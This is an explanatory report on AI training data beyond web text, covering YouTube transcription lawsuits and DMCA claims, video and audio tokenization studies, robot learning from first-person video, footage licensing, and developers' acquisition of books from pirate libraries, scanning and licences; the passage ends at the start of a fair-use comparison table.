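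Google also said its models "are trained on some YouTube content" under its agreements with creators. Google's rules let it use YouTube data to develop features for the video platform, but it is unclear whether they also cover a chatbot, which is a separate commercial service. Geoffrey Lottenberg, an intellectual property lawyer whom the newspaper consulted, found the wording vague and thought the question could end up in court.

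Since December 2024, YouTube has let creators switch on a setting that allows third parties to train AI models on their videos. The setting is off by default and doesn't affect Google's own use of the videos.

### The suit over transcripts

David Millette, a video creator, sued OpenAI in August 2024, four months after the newspaper's investigation. MLex's *Litigation over YouTube user claims around transcribing videos to train AI* quotes his complaint about "the surreptitious, non-consensual transcription of millions of YouTube users' videos". The figure of millions is plausible, since the average YouTube video is 615 seconds long by Epoch AI's figures, and a million hours would therefore be nearly six million videos.

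Millette at first claimed unfair competition and unjust enrichment under state law. Law360's *Millette v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* reports that OpenAI called the suit a "carbon copy" of claims other courts had already thrown out, and that a California judge dismissed the state-law claims in March 2025. The creators dropped a similar suit against Nvidia at about the same time and one against Google a few weeks later, leaving OpenAI as the only defendant of the three, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *YouTube creator Petryazhna (of Millette suit) voluntarily dismisses suit v. Google* (2025).

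The remainder of Millette's case moved to New York, where it joined the much larger litigation over books and newspapers. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* covered twelve actions against OpenAI, which had wanted them all heard in California. A map of AI copyright cases by Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) still listed Millette's suit before Judge Sidney Stein at the end of August 2026.

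*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties in the combined litigation asked Stein in September to rule on fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6. He had not ruled when the article appeared on November 11, so no court had decided whether OpenAI was entitled to train GPT-4 on the transcripts, three and a half years after the model's release.

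### The suits over downloading

Other creators have instead brought claims over how developers got the videos, regardless of how they used them later. Three of them, led by a company called Ted Entertainment, have sued several AI developers under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.

Their suit against OpenAI, filed in April 2026, is about downloads for the video generator Sora. But a developer who wants transcripts must also obtain the audio from YouTube, so a ruling against this kind of downloading could also affect transcription. Google already has the files and doesn't need to bypass its own protections.

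The argument depends on a distinction that Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains between access controls, which prevent people from reaching a work, and copy controls, which let them reach it but stop them copying it. Section 1201 forbids selling tools that defeat either kind, but it forbids using such tools only against access controls. If YouTube's protections merely prevent copying, a developer who defeats them has not broken Section 1201.

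Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists five protections that OpenAI allegedly got around:

- a "rolling cipher", a calculation that the player must complete before YouTube will send the video;
- blocks and speed limits on internet addresses that request too much;
- links to video files that work only briefly and for one viewing session;
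- CAPTCHA tests, which ask visitors to show that they are human;
- cryptographic tokens showing that a request came from an authorised player.

OpenAI argues that nothing controls access to the videos, because anyone can watch them. It also argues that the five measures control copying rather than access, and that the creators have not adequately alleged that the measures were in place at the time. Ted Entertainment replies that every viewer goes through the protections without noticing, because YouTube's player handles them, and that permission to watch a stream does not include permission to take the file. The creators add that fair use is not a defense, because they are not suing for infringement. If courts agree, a developer could be liable for downloading videos even if training on them is fair use.

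The same disagreement is older than the AI cases. Yout, a site that lets people save YouTube videos, asked a Connecticut court to declare that its service did not break the law. In 2022 the court found that Yout had failed to show this. The site's operator appealed, with support from GitHub and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube’s Alleged Copyright Barriers*).

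Judges have so far let the creators' claims against AI developers go forward. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in August 2026 that Snap must face them. Ted Entertainment's brief says that the court considered the same five protections and found it plausible that each controlled access. The same week, a Massachusetts court accepted similar reasoning about the rolling cipher in two cases against the music-generator company Suno.

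ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, lost its motion in October. ByteDance (2026) had argued that the creators lacked standing, but the judge found it plausible that they had been harmed and that the company had circumvented at least some of the protections (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). A week later, another judge let the case against Apple proceed (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). A New York judge has since refused to dismiss a suit against the video company Runway (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

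In these early rulings, a judge assumes that the creators' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so none of the companies has yet been found liable. The creators may find it harder to prove those allegations. Amazon, for example, says that they have failed to link it to the datasets in question and that their case is "entirely speculative", according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*.

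Damages could still be large, because the statute allows $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted each video as one act, damages for six million videos would be at least $1.2 billion, or about 12 cents per token in a million hours of speech. The court is set to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on December 17, 2026.

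## Training directly on video and audio

Developers can also train a model on the pictures and sound that a transcript leaves out, which yields far more tokens from the same footage. The transcript of an hour of talk has about 10,000 tokens, while the pictures from that hour can provide a million. Most of the evidence on whether those tokens can replace text dates from 2026 and is less encouraging than the token counts.

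### How frames and sound become tokens

To turn an image into tokens, software divides it into a grid of small squares called patches. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, shrank images to 224 by 224 pixels and cut them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 tokens, each a list of numbers describing one patch. Other developers use a codebook, a fixed list of patterns, and replace each patch with the number of the pattern that fits it best. The image becomes a sequence of these numbers, and a model can learn to predict the next one just as it predicts the next piece of a word.

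The number of tokens needed for a picture depends on its size and on how much of it each token covers. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) that uses one token for every 16 by 16 pixels. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 1,024 tokens, and one with twice the width and height takes 4,096. The encoder behind Epoch AI's estimate compressed a small picture into just 32 tokens. A few tokens may be enough to show that a street has a shop, but a model needs many more to redraw the street with a legible sign over the shop.

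Developers also choose how many frames of a video to keep. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used one frame every five seconds, and its totals work out at 576 tokens a frame. BAAI kept an average of 0.27 frames a second. The table applies these choices to the 10 trillion seconds of video that Epoch AI estimated the internet held in 2024.

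| Method | Tokens per second of video | Tokens in 10 trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 22 | 220 trillion |
| Hwang and colleagues | 115 | 1,150 trillion |
| Emu3.5, at 1,024 tokens a frame | 276 | 2,800 trillion |
| The same, keeping all 30 frames a second | 30,720 | 307,000 trillion |

The footage is the same in every row. Dividing it more finely produces more tokens without adding much that a model could learn, so a claim that video holds several times as much data as the web means little unless it states the rate at which video is converted to tokens.

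Training on a token for a patch of sky takes as much computation as training on a token for a word. At BAAI's rate, an hour of video takes about a hundred times as much computation to train on as its transcript, so developers discard more than 99% of the frames.

Audio is converted into tokens in a similar way. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, turned each second of audio into 40 tokens from a codebook of about 4,000, so an hour of recording becomes 144,000 tokens. MiMo-Audio, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in September 2025, represents each second with 200 codes and packs them into about six positions before they reach the main model. An hour of recording therefore becomes 720,000 codes, packed into 22,500 positions.

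### What developers have trained on

Google has the largest supply of video. CNBC reported in June 2025 that the company was training both Gemini and its video generator Veo 3 on YouTube, which then had about 20 billion videos. Google confirmed it used YouTube but said it relied on only part of the library and honoured its agreements with creators and media companies. It has not published how many hours it used. CNBC calculated that 1% of the library would be 2.3 billion minutes, or about 38 million hours.

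BAAI disclosed much more about Emu3.5. Its researchers gathered about 63 million videos from open datasets, public websites and partner companies, totaling roughly 790 years, or 6.9 million hours. Software split each video into scenes and kept one frame from the middle of each short scene and several from longer ones. Whisper transcribed the speech, and the researchers combined the frames and words into a single chronological sequence. They filtered out "talking-head" videos, in which someone simply faces the camera. The pictures in these videos hardly change, although they are some of the best videos for a developer who wants transcripts.

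The model trained on nearly 14 trillion tokens, and 55% of them, about 7.6 trillion, came from these sequences of frames and speech. The transcripts can account for only about 1% of those, since 6.9 million hours of uninterrupted talk would come to 67 billion tokens. Nearly all the rest were visual tokens, and the researchers gave each one half the weight of a text token so that they would not dominate the training.

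Video has already supplied trillions of tokens to a single model, *Emu3.5*, which BAAI trained on video alongside text. The model started from Alibaba's Qwen3, which had been trained on 36 trillion tokens, and about a fifth of the further training was on text alone. BAAI emphasises the model's gains in making and editing pictures, where it judged *Emu3.5* comparable to one of Google's image models.

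Researchers outside the big companies now have a larger collection than BAAI's. In August 2026 LAION, a German nonprofit, released its Big Video Dataset of 80 million videos, totalling 10 million hours. According to gen-ai.news' *LAION drops massive open video dataset with 10 million hours of footage* (2026), models trained on it did up to 2.1 percentage points better than models trained on InternVid, an earlier collection. Much of the footage is probably under copyright, and LAION appears to rely on a 2024 ruling by a Hamburg court that allowed copying for non-commercial research. A company training a commercial model on the dataset would need another justification.

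Open video collections also shrink. YT-Temporal-1B, which Hwang and colleagues used, originally covered about 20 million YouTube videos, but only 17 million were still online when they trained their model.

Xiaomi has disclosed the largest audio training set, more than 100 million hours of recordings for its MiMo-Audio model. That is a hundred times as much as OpenAI reportedly transcribed from YouTube. It amounts to at least 360 billion seconds, while Epoch AI had estimated that all public audio totals 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds. Either Xiaomi obtained a large share of the world's recordings or the estimate was too low. From a few examples, the model learned to do several tasks its developers had not trained it to do, such as changing the voice in a recording. These tasks again involve sound, so they don't show whether audio can make up for missing text.

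### Early experiments on mixing kinds of data

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), by Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues, defines two kinds of data as competing if a model trained on both predicts them worse than two separate models, each trained on the same amount of its own kind, and as synergistic if the joint model does better. In the formula the researchers fitted, combining two kinds of data brings a fixed benefit and a penalty that shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. They called the point at which the benefit overtakes the penalty the competition barrier.

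The researchers then trained a model on speech and text that was large enough, by their formula, to cross the barrier, and it crossed as predicted. The result is encouraging for adding new kinds of data to text, but recorded speech is already language, which makes it the easiest case. The test also averaged performance on speech and text, so a large gain in one could hide a small loss in the other.

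Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, on mixtures of captioned images, web pages with pictures, and plain text. The models' errors fell with more computation at almost the same rate as those of text-only models. By their formula, a model trained with ten times the computation should have about 3.4 times as many parameters and train on 3.0 times as many tokens, which is close to the equal growth that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text.

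A model can therefore absorb image tokens in about the same quantities as text tokens, which supports adding the two together in a forecast. But the experiment did not show that images improve a model's language. Only 10% of the data in the main mixture was text on its own, and a competing paper, *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), points out that several studies of this kind added text and changed the mixture at the same time.

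### Whether seeing helps a model to read and reason

A cleaner test keeps the amount of text constant and adds pictures. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) does this for models of up to 3 billion parameters, using 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks was about the same with and without the multimodal data, so by that measure the data did not substitute for more text.

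The one notable exception was that the models trained on pictures did much better at finding routes through mazes and working out positions on a map, even though the questions were entirely in words. This advantage grew with model size.

Pictures on the web usually come with captions, so a model trained on both might improve at language because of the captions. *More Than Seeing* (2026) controls for this by comparing two matched sets of models, one trained with the visual content blanked out. Their average scores on 15 text benchmarks were nearly identical. The models trained with the pictures visible scored higher in coding, commonsense and general understanding, so they presumably scored slightly lower in other subjects.

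Video gives much the same result. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) compares a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with one that also received 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images and recorded actions. The second model answered questions about pictures better, and the researchers found that visual data had little effect on language ability. Even unlabelled video improved the answers about pictures.

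The Meta study is closer to what a developer short of text might try. Hwang and colleagues continued training a small language model (1.7 billion parameters), which had finished its text training, on silent YouTube clips without captions. The model had to predict the description of the next patch from all the patches before it. They then gave it the same instruction training on images as an otherwise identical model that had not been trained on the clips.

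| Average score (%) | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|
| 4 video benchmarks | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| 10 image benchmarks | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| 14 text benchmarks | 48.0 | 48.9 |

The video model's 0.9-point lead on text is weak evidence that video helps. The original language model scored 51.4 before any visual training, and both versions scored lower than that afterward, though the one trained with video lost less. Much of the difference between them came from a set of hard reasoning problems on which the video model was 5.5 points ahead. The researchers report that two rounds of instruction training from the same starting point could differ on those problems by 11.7 points.

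Their experiment also casts doubt on how much video a developer could usefully add. The improvements in seeing all appeared within the first 19.5 billion visual tokens of training, or about 47,000 hours of footage. Another 108,000 hours changed the average video and image scores by less than half a point. A larger model might keep learning for longer, and more frames per second might help, but the researchers have not tested either. They also don't know whether the order of the frames mattered, and if it did not, still photographs might have worked as well.

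Khandelwal and colleagues found that pictures do some harm. They ran 268 experiments on mixtures of text, images and audio and expressed the effect of images on text as a reduction in the amount of text:

effective text = actual text × e^(−0.558h)

Here h is the share of visual tokens in the training data. If a developer adds 100 billion visual tokens to a trillion tokens of text, h is about 0.09 and the text is worth 5% less, which is equivalent to losing about 50 billion of its tokens. Audio had no reliable effect on the value of the text.

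This seems to contradict the studies that found no harm, perhaps because the researchers measured different things. Khandelwal and colleagues measured prediction error, which can reveal much smaller changes than benchmark scores can. By their formula, losing 5% of the text raises the part of the error that depends on data by less than 2%. That increase would be too small to notice in an average over 16 benchmarks. The exact coefficient depends on how the researchers made their tokens, and the visual data consisted of images with captions rather than long videos.

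Their result on repetition matters more for the forecasts. Repeated images lost their value much sooner than repeated text, which stays useful for about four passes. A second pass was worth 63% of a pass over new images, a third was worth 23%, and no number of repeats brought the total above the value of two passes over new images. For audio, the limit was 2.8. Epoch AI's most optimistic illustration, which reached 24,000 trillion tokens, assumed ten useful passes over everything. If images and video are worth only two passes, that total falls to about 11,000 trillion. The models in these experiments activate only some of their parameters for each token, and such models may stop benefiting from repeated data sooner than others.

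Evidence that text helps models learn from visual data is much easier to find than evidence of the reverse. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments that kept visual data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. Every increase in text improved both the models' understanding of pictures and the pictures they generated. A developer who starts training on video may therefore want more text rather than less.

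The case for a deeper benefit is based on spatial reasoning. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied ten models trained on both images and text. They identified a direction in the models' internal numbers that was associated with vision and removed it while the models answered text-only questions. The models then did worse on problems such as mentally rotating an object or folding paper. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the effect was mostly limited to spatial problems. In the one 32-billion-parameter model they tested, it extended to matching objects with visual properties.

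So the models use what they learned from pictures when they reason about space in words. That doesn't prove they reason better than a model trained with the same computation on more text, but together with the maze results it makes a benefit likely. Advocates of video can also argue that the benefit grows with scale and that all of these models are tiny by 2026 standards. On present evidence, though, it would be a mistake to treat a token of video as equivalent to a token of text. Video teaches a model to see and probably helps with space and movement, but it leaves the demand for text on other subjects about the same.

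### Robots and first-person video

Unlike language models, robots never had a large supply of data to learn from. The usual way to collect it is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records every movement. This is slow and needs a robot for each operator, so several groups have turned to egocentric video, which people film with a camera on their head or body while they cook, fold laundry or repair things.

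The collections grew quickly in 2026. *EgoScale* (2026), from NVIDIA, uses 20,854 hours of such footage, and *DreamDojo* (2026) uses 44,000. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026), a California company, announced DYNA-2, a model trained on more than a million hours of human video with no robot data in pretraining. The company says that performance improved smoothly with every increase in hours and that it sees a path to 10 million.

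*A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, a newsletter's critical reading of the announcement, gives the figures. On 14 tasks, after some further training on robot data, the success rate rose with the amount of human video:

| Hours of human video | Average success on 14 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

Each step in the table multiplies the footage by ten, and the last step raised success by 8 points, less than half as much as the one before. Success is still rising with more footage, but unevenly. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, it went from 0% at 100,000 hours to 90% at a million. Much of the press coverage quoted a rise from 20% to between 80% and 90%, but that was for a single manufacturing task.

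Dyna Robotics ran and scored the tests itself and has released neither the model nor the data. Outsiders could repeat part of the work, because 27 of the 39 tasks in a separate test come from a public dataset. The Chinese company JD has reported a similar pattern in its own tests, with up to 53,000 hours of data.

### Why raw footage is not yet robot experience

A video of a person opening a jar shows what happened to the jar, but not how far a robot should turn each joint or how wide it should open its gripper. The robot also has a different body from the person, with different reach and often no fingers, and it sees the scene from another angle. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) gives these gaps as the reason a video collection's usefulness depends on its labels as well as its size.

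Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ego2Robot*, built a system that tries to close the gaps automatically:

1. Software finds 21 points on each hand and converts them into the position of a gripper. The distance between the thumb and a point near the first two fingertips sets how far the gripper opens.
2. It smooths the movement and slows it by a factor of between 1.7 and 4, because people work much faster than robots under remote control.
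3. It erases the person's arms from the video and fills in the background.
4. It looks for a place where the robot could stand and still reach everything, calculates the angle of each joint and draws the robot into the scene.
5. It rejects clips in which the robot would hit itself, make an impossible jump or appear to be doing something other than the original task.

The team started with about 1,940 hours of human video and ended with 18,561 hours of robot data. Most of the increase comes from drawing the same actions with 15 different robots. The data averages about 1,240 hours per robot, less than the original human video, so the added hours bring more variety in robot bodies rather than in human activity.

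Wang and colleagues found that the converted data helped. They trained one model on 6,565 hours of ordinary robot data and another on an equal mixture of robot and converted data, with the same number of training steps. In simulation, the mixture raised the success rate from 62.2% to 68.1% on familiar scenes and from 50.9% to 53.5% on scenes with random changes. When three quarters of the data was converted, the success rate on changed scenes was slightly lower than with robot data alone.

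A test of another system suggests that the footage is of little use without the conversion. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites the test, in which a robot trained directly on human video succeeded 3% of the time. The rate rose to 43% when the researchers added a component for predicting actions, and to 51% with the full conversion.

Processing can also become the bottleneck. Lorica (2026) reports in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* that Dyna Robotics originally prepared 14,000 hours of recordings a week. At that rate, a million hours would have taken well over a year. The company raised the rate to 440,000 hours a week, which cuts the time to a little over two weeks.

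Even well-labelled footage may teach some things poorly. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next frames of a first-person video from the opening frame and the person's movements. They increased the footage from 300 to 30,000 hours and measured separately how well the models placed the hands and the objects the hands were moving. The models soon placed the hands almost correctly, but their placement of the objects improved more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. For example, a model might show correctly positioned hands folding a sheet of paper that had the wrong shape.

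Adding data was also an inefficient way to improve the hands. When the researchers drew a skeleton of the person's arms and fingers into the model's input, the model produced better hands with 1,000 hours of data than it had with 30,000 hours and no skeleton. A new training method that put more weight on the objects raised the objects' score, but a large gap remained. Dyna's results don't contradict this, since a robot can finish a task without predicting exactly how a cloth will crumple. They suggest that a robot's success rate and its ability to predict how objects behave may improve at different speeds.

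Very little of this footage was already on the internet. The 30,000 hours came from a company called Mecka, which recorded 14,019 people in homes, bakeries, farms and repair shops for an average of about two hours each. When robotics companies call video abundant, they often mean that it is cheap to make.

### The market for footage

Developers of video generators also pay for unpublished video. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that OpenAI, Google and other companies were buying unused footage from YouTubers and other creators, usually for $1 to $4 a minute. High-resolution and drone footage cost more. One broker, Troveo, had paid creators over $5 million by then, enough to buy between 21,000 and 83,000 hours at those prices.

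Adobe had commissioned footage the year before for its own video generator. According to Bloomberg, it offered photographers and artists about $120 for a set of short clips of people walking, using their hands or showing emotions, and paid an average of $2.62 a minute. Reuters reported in April 2024 that buyers were paying $2 to $4 for a short video and $100 to $300 an hour for longer films, or roughly $2 to $5 a minute.

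These prices are affordable for thousands of hours but not for millions. At $1 to $4 a minute, the 6.9 million hours of video used to train Emu3.5 would have cost $400 million to $1.7 billion. This helps explain why developers have fought in court over downloads from YouTube while buying only small amounts of special footage.

Stock libraries license material to AI developers in bulk. Shutterstock signed a six-year agreement with OpenAI in 2023 that covered images, videos and music, and Reuters reported that Shutterstock's early deals with Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta were worth $25 million to $50 million each. Such libraries include descriptions of every clip, which developers need to teach a generator to interpret requests. Moonvalley, a start-up, trained its Marey video generator entirely on licensed footage so that film studios could use it without worrying about copyright claims.

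Film studios own some of the best-made footage, but their catalogues are small. In September 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let Runway, a developer of video generators, build a private model from its catalogue of more than 20,000 films and television titles. Lionsgate wanted to use the model for storyboards, backgrounds and effects. A year later TheWrap reported that the project had run into trouble, partly over actors' rights and partly because the catalogue was too small for training. One person familiar with the project told TheWrap that even Disney's catalogue would not be big enough.

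## Books: pirate libraries, scanned copies and library collections

The world's stock of books is also small compared with the web. In 2010 Google, which was scanning the collections of large libraries, counted about 130 million distinct books. Google counted each edition as a separate book, so the number of different texts was lower, but publishers have added many titles since.

The number of tokens in a book varies widely between collections. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports 248 billion tokens in about a million scanned volumes from Harvard Library, or about 250,000 tokens per volume. The 492,281 Norwegian books used in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) held 18 billion words, or about 37,000 words per book. Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books that became part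 of the Pile, takes up about 108 billion bytes. At four bytes per token, that is 27 billion tokens, or about 137,000 per book.

| Collection | Tokens per book | 130 million books at that rate | Compared with the text of the indexed web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian books | 46,000 | 6 trillion | 1% |
| Books3 | 138,000 | 18 trillion | 3.5% |
| Harvard Library | 247,000 | 32 trillion | 6% |

Harvard's volumes are mostly old and long, and many are in languages that take more tokens than English. The Norwegian collection comes from a national library that has digitised almost every book in the language, presumably including many short ones. Books3 is the closest to what a bookshop sells, so 18 trillion tokens is the best single guess. If datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, adding those tokens to the text of the web would postpone the shortage by two weeks.

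Forecasters therefore expected books to matter more for their quality than for their volume. In its 2022 forecast, Epoch AI counted books among the high-quality text that developers would use up first. Researchers later weakened this expectation when they found that filtered web text could beat hand-picked collections of books and papers. A mixture of books and web pages might still be better than either alone, and Meta used one for its first Llama model. Books made up 4.5% of the training data, and Meta trained the model on them about 2.2 times, compared with about once for most of the web text.

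### Downloading from pirate libraries

The quickest way to get books in bulk was to download them from a shadow library, a site that gives away copyrighted books and papers without permission. Anthropic began doing this soon after it was founded. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 in January or February 2021. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror.

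At the average number of tokens per book in Books3, seven million copies would hold nearly a trillion tokens. Some were duplicates, but the LibGen download alone probably contained more text than the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3.

Meta tried to license books before it decided to train on pirated copies, according to the same court's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). It downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether such books were worth licensing, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. But individual authors, not publishers, generally held the right to license books for AI training, and only one publisher proposed a price. In spring 2023, after employees took the matter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the downloaded copies instead. It then confirmed that LibGen had most of the titles it had been negotiating for,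 and stopped pursuing licences. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, which combines several shadow libraries.

Some Meta employees objected to licensing books because of the price, the delay and the legal risk. In messages quoted in The Atlantic's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (2025), one researcher called a proposed deal "unreasonably expensive" and a manager complained that publishers took more than four weeks to deliver the data. A director of engineering warned that licensing even one book would undermine a fair use defence.

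The evidence about OpenAI is indirect. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested its models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher, in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*. The test asks a model to pick out the original passage from among paraphrases, which is easier if the model has seen the book. On text behind the publisher's paywall, GPT-4o scored 82%, where 50% would mean the test can't tell books the model has seen from books it hasn't. This suggests that OpenAI trained on the paywalled text, but 34 books is a small sample, and one of the researchers founded the publisher.

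Anthropic trained on only part of what it downloaded. Its engineers chose subsets of the pirated collections for different models and compared the results of training on more, fewer or different books. After three authors sued in 2024, the company handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training data, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over the spreadsheet when the court ruled that June. The court did not record how many books each model was trained on.

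### Buying and scanning print

Anthropic later became less keen on pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse.

His team instead bought millions of print books from distributors and retailers, often second-hand, for many millions of dollars. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages to fit the scanners, scanned them, and threw away the paper. Each book became a PDF with searchable text. Anthropic trained at least two models on parts of this collection, using only a fraction of the scanned books for each.

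The court did not record a cost per book, but those totals suggest a few dollars per copy. Scanning services that cut books apart charge the public about a dollar per hundred pages, so a 370-page book, roughly Harvard's average, would cost about $4 to scan. A reasonable estimate for buying and scanning one book is therefore $10.

### Library collections and publishers' licences

Libraries can supply books without a purchase, but mostly old ones. Harvard began scanning its collection with Google in 2006. In 2025 a group based at its law school library released the text of 983,004 volumes that it believed to be out of copyright. The text comes to about 242 billion tokens, or 1.6% of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3.

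At least 60% of the volumes in Harvard's scanned collection date from 1820 to 1920, so a model can learn little from them about modern science or current usage. Cargnelutti and colleagues also warn that the books contain racist, sexist and colonial attitudes. The books are out of copyright, but the group released its files under a noncommercial licence, at least at first, so a company would need the group's permission to train a product on them. Google's collection is far larger. By 2019 it had scanned more than 40 million books, which perhaps hold 5.5 trillion tokens, but many of them are still in copyright.

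The alternative to buying copies of recent books is a publisher's licence. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered authors of some nonfiction titles a deal with a technology company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft. The fee was $5,000 per title for three years of training, split equally between author and publisher, and authors could refuse. Wiley, an academic publisher, reported $23 million from one AI licence in its 2024 financial year. Publishers Weekly suggests that the court was thinking of one of these deals when it wrote that Turvey might have reached agreements if he had kept talking.

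At the average number of tokens per book in Books3, a licensing fee of $5,000 a title comes to about $36,000 per million tokens. Licensing seven million books at that price would cost $35 billion, while buying and scanning them would cost about $70 million.

### What books add to a model

Meta's employees considered books valuable training data, and one wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". Meta's expert witness in the Kadrey case described books as "long but consistent", meaning that a book keeps to one style and structure for hundreds of pages. Training on books helps a model learn to keep track of long documents and conversations, because it has to use details from early chapters to predict later ones. Books also tend to be better written than web pages. These are the opinions of people who worked for or advised Meta, and the court didn't need to decide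 how large the benefit was.

The Norwegian study measured what copyrighted works were worth to a model, a question the culture ministry wanted answered after publishers and authors asked the government for compensation. De la Rosa and colleagues trained one model with 7 billion parameters on 40 billion words of web pages, public-domain works and other openly available text, and another on 82 billion words that also included copyrighted books and newspapers. Each model processed about 256 billion tokens, so the first went through its text about three times and the second about twice. The researchers then trained the first model further on different parts of the copyrighted collection and compared the results with the original on 28 tasks.

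| Copyrighted text added | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Books and newspapers, from the start of training | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers, in further training | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books originally written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

The copyrighted text helped, but newspapers improved results about twice as much as nonfiction books, despite containing fewer words. The result for fiction is not as bad as it looks, because none of the tasks tested creative writing or understanding of plots, and the model trained on fiction wrote more varied text.

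Some of the gain probably came from something other than the copyrighted works. The two main datasets differed by 42 billion words, but only about 26 billion of those were from copyrighted works, because the researchers also added foreign-language text to keep the languages in proportion. The models given further training had also trained for 16% longer than the model they were compared with. A fairer comparison would have given that model the same extra training on its original text.

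The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model that the French company Mistral had already trained, mainly on English. They suggest that the model may already have been trained on similar books, or that good text matters less once a model has been trained on enough text of any kind. If the second explanation is right, books would be most useful to developers working in small languages. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right because Mistral does not disclose its training data.

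*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tested whether models do better on books that are in Books3. Jia and Nagaraj gave models passages from 12,916 books with a character's name removed and asked for the missing name. Books in the collection might be easier simply because they are better known, so the researchers accounted for this using publication year, which affected a book's chances of being in Books3. Models still did significantly better on books in Books3, and the advantage was larger for less popular books.

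Having the full text made more difference for obscure books, perhaps because a model is more likely to have been trained on reviews, summaries and quotations of popular ones. But filling in a name tests whether a model can recall a particular book, while a developer wants to know whether training on the book improves the model's answers about everything else. Sag makes a similar objection in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, writing that the reported gain of 21% to 23% reflects the study's method and its very narrow definition of performance.

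Studies that change the mixture of sources are more useful to a developer, but their results conflict. In 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, leaving out a different kind of source each time. Leaving out books or web pages did some of the most harm to the models' ability to answer questions. DoReMi, the method that raised the share of YouTube subtitles in the Pile, cut the share of Books3 from 6.8% to 2.2%, and the resulting model performed better on average. Both results could be right if a model needs some books but the Pile had more than enough.

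The claim about long documents has better support. In 2024, a Princeton team compared sources of long documents and found that books and code repositories worked very well, as long as the mixture also included good short texts. More than 629,000 of Harvard's volumes have over 100,000 tokens each, a length that few web pages reach.

A developer can still build a reasonable model without copyrighted books. In 2025, the Common Pile project trained two models with 7 billion parameters using only openly licensed and public-domain text, including old books. They performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, at least one of which had been trained on Books3. Those Llama models were two years old by then, so the experiment doesn't show that a leading developer could do without copyrighted books. Books seem to improve general ability modestly and the handling of long texts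 more, roughly as forecasters expected of a small, high-quality source.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025, that the company had used their books in three ways, each of which needed its own justification. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled in a similar case against Meta. The table shows how each judge applied the four factors of fair use.

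| Factor | Anthropic: copies for training | Anthropic: scans of purchased books | Anthropic: pirated library | Meta: copies for training |
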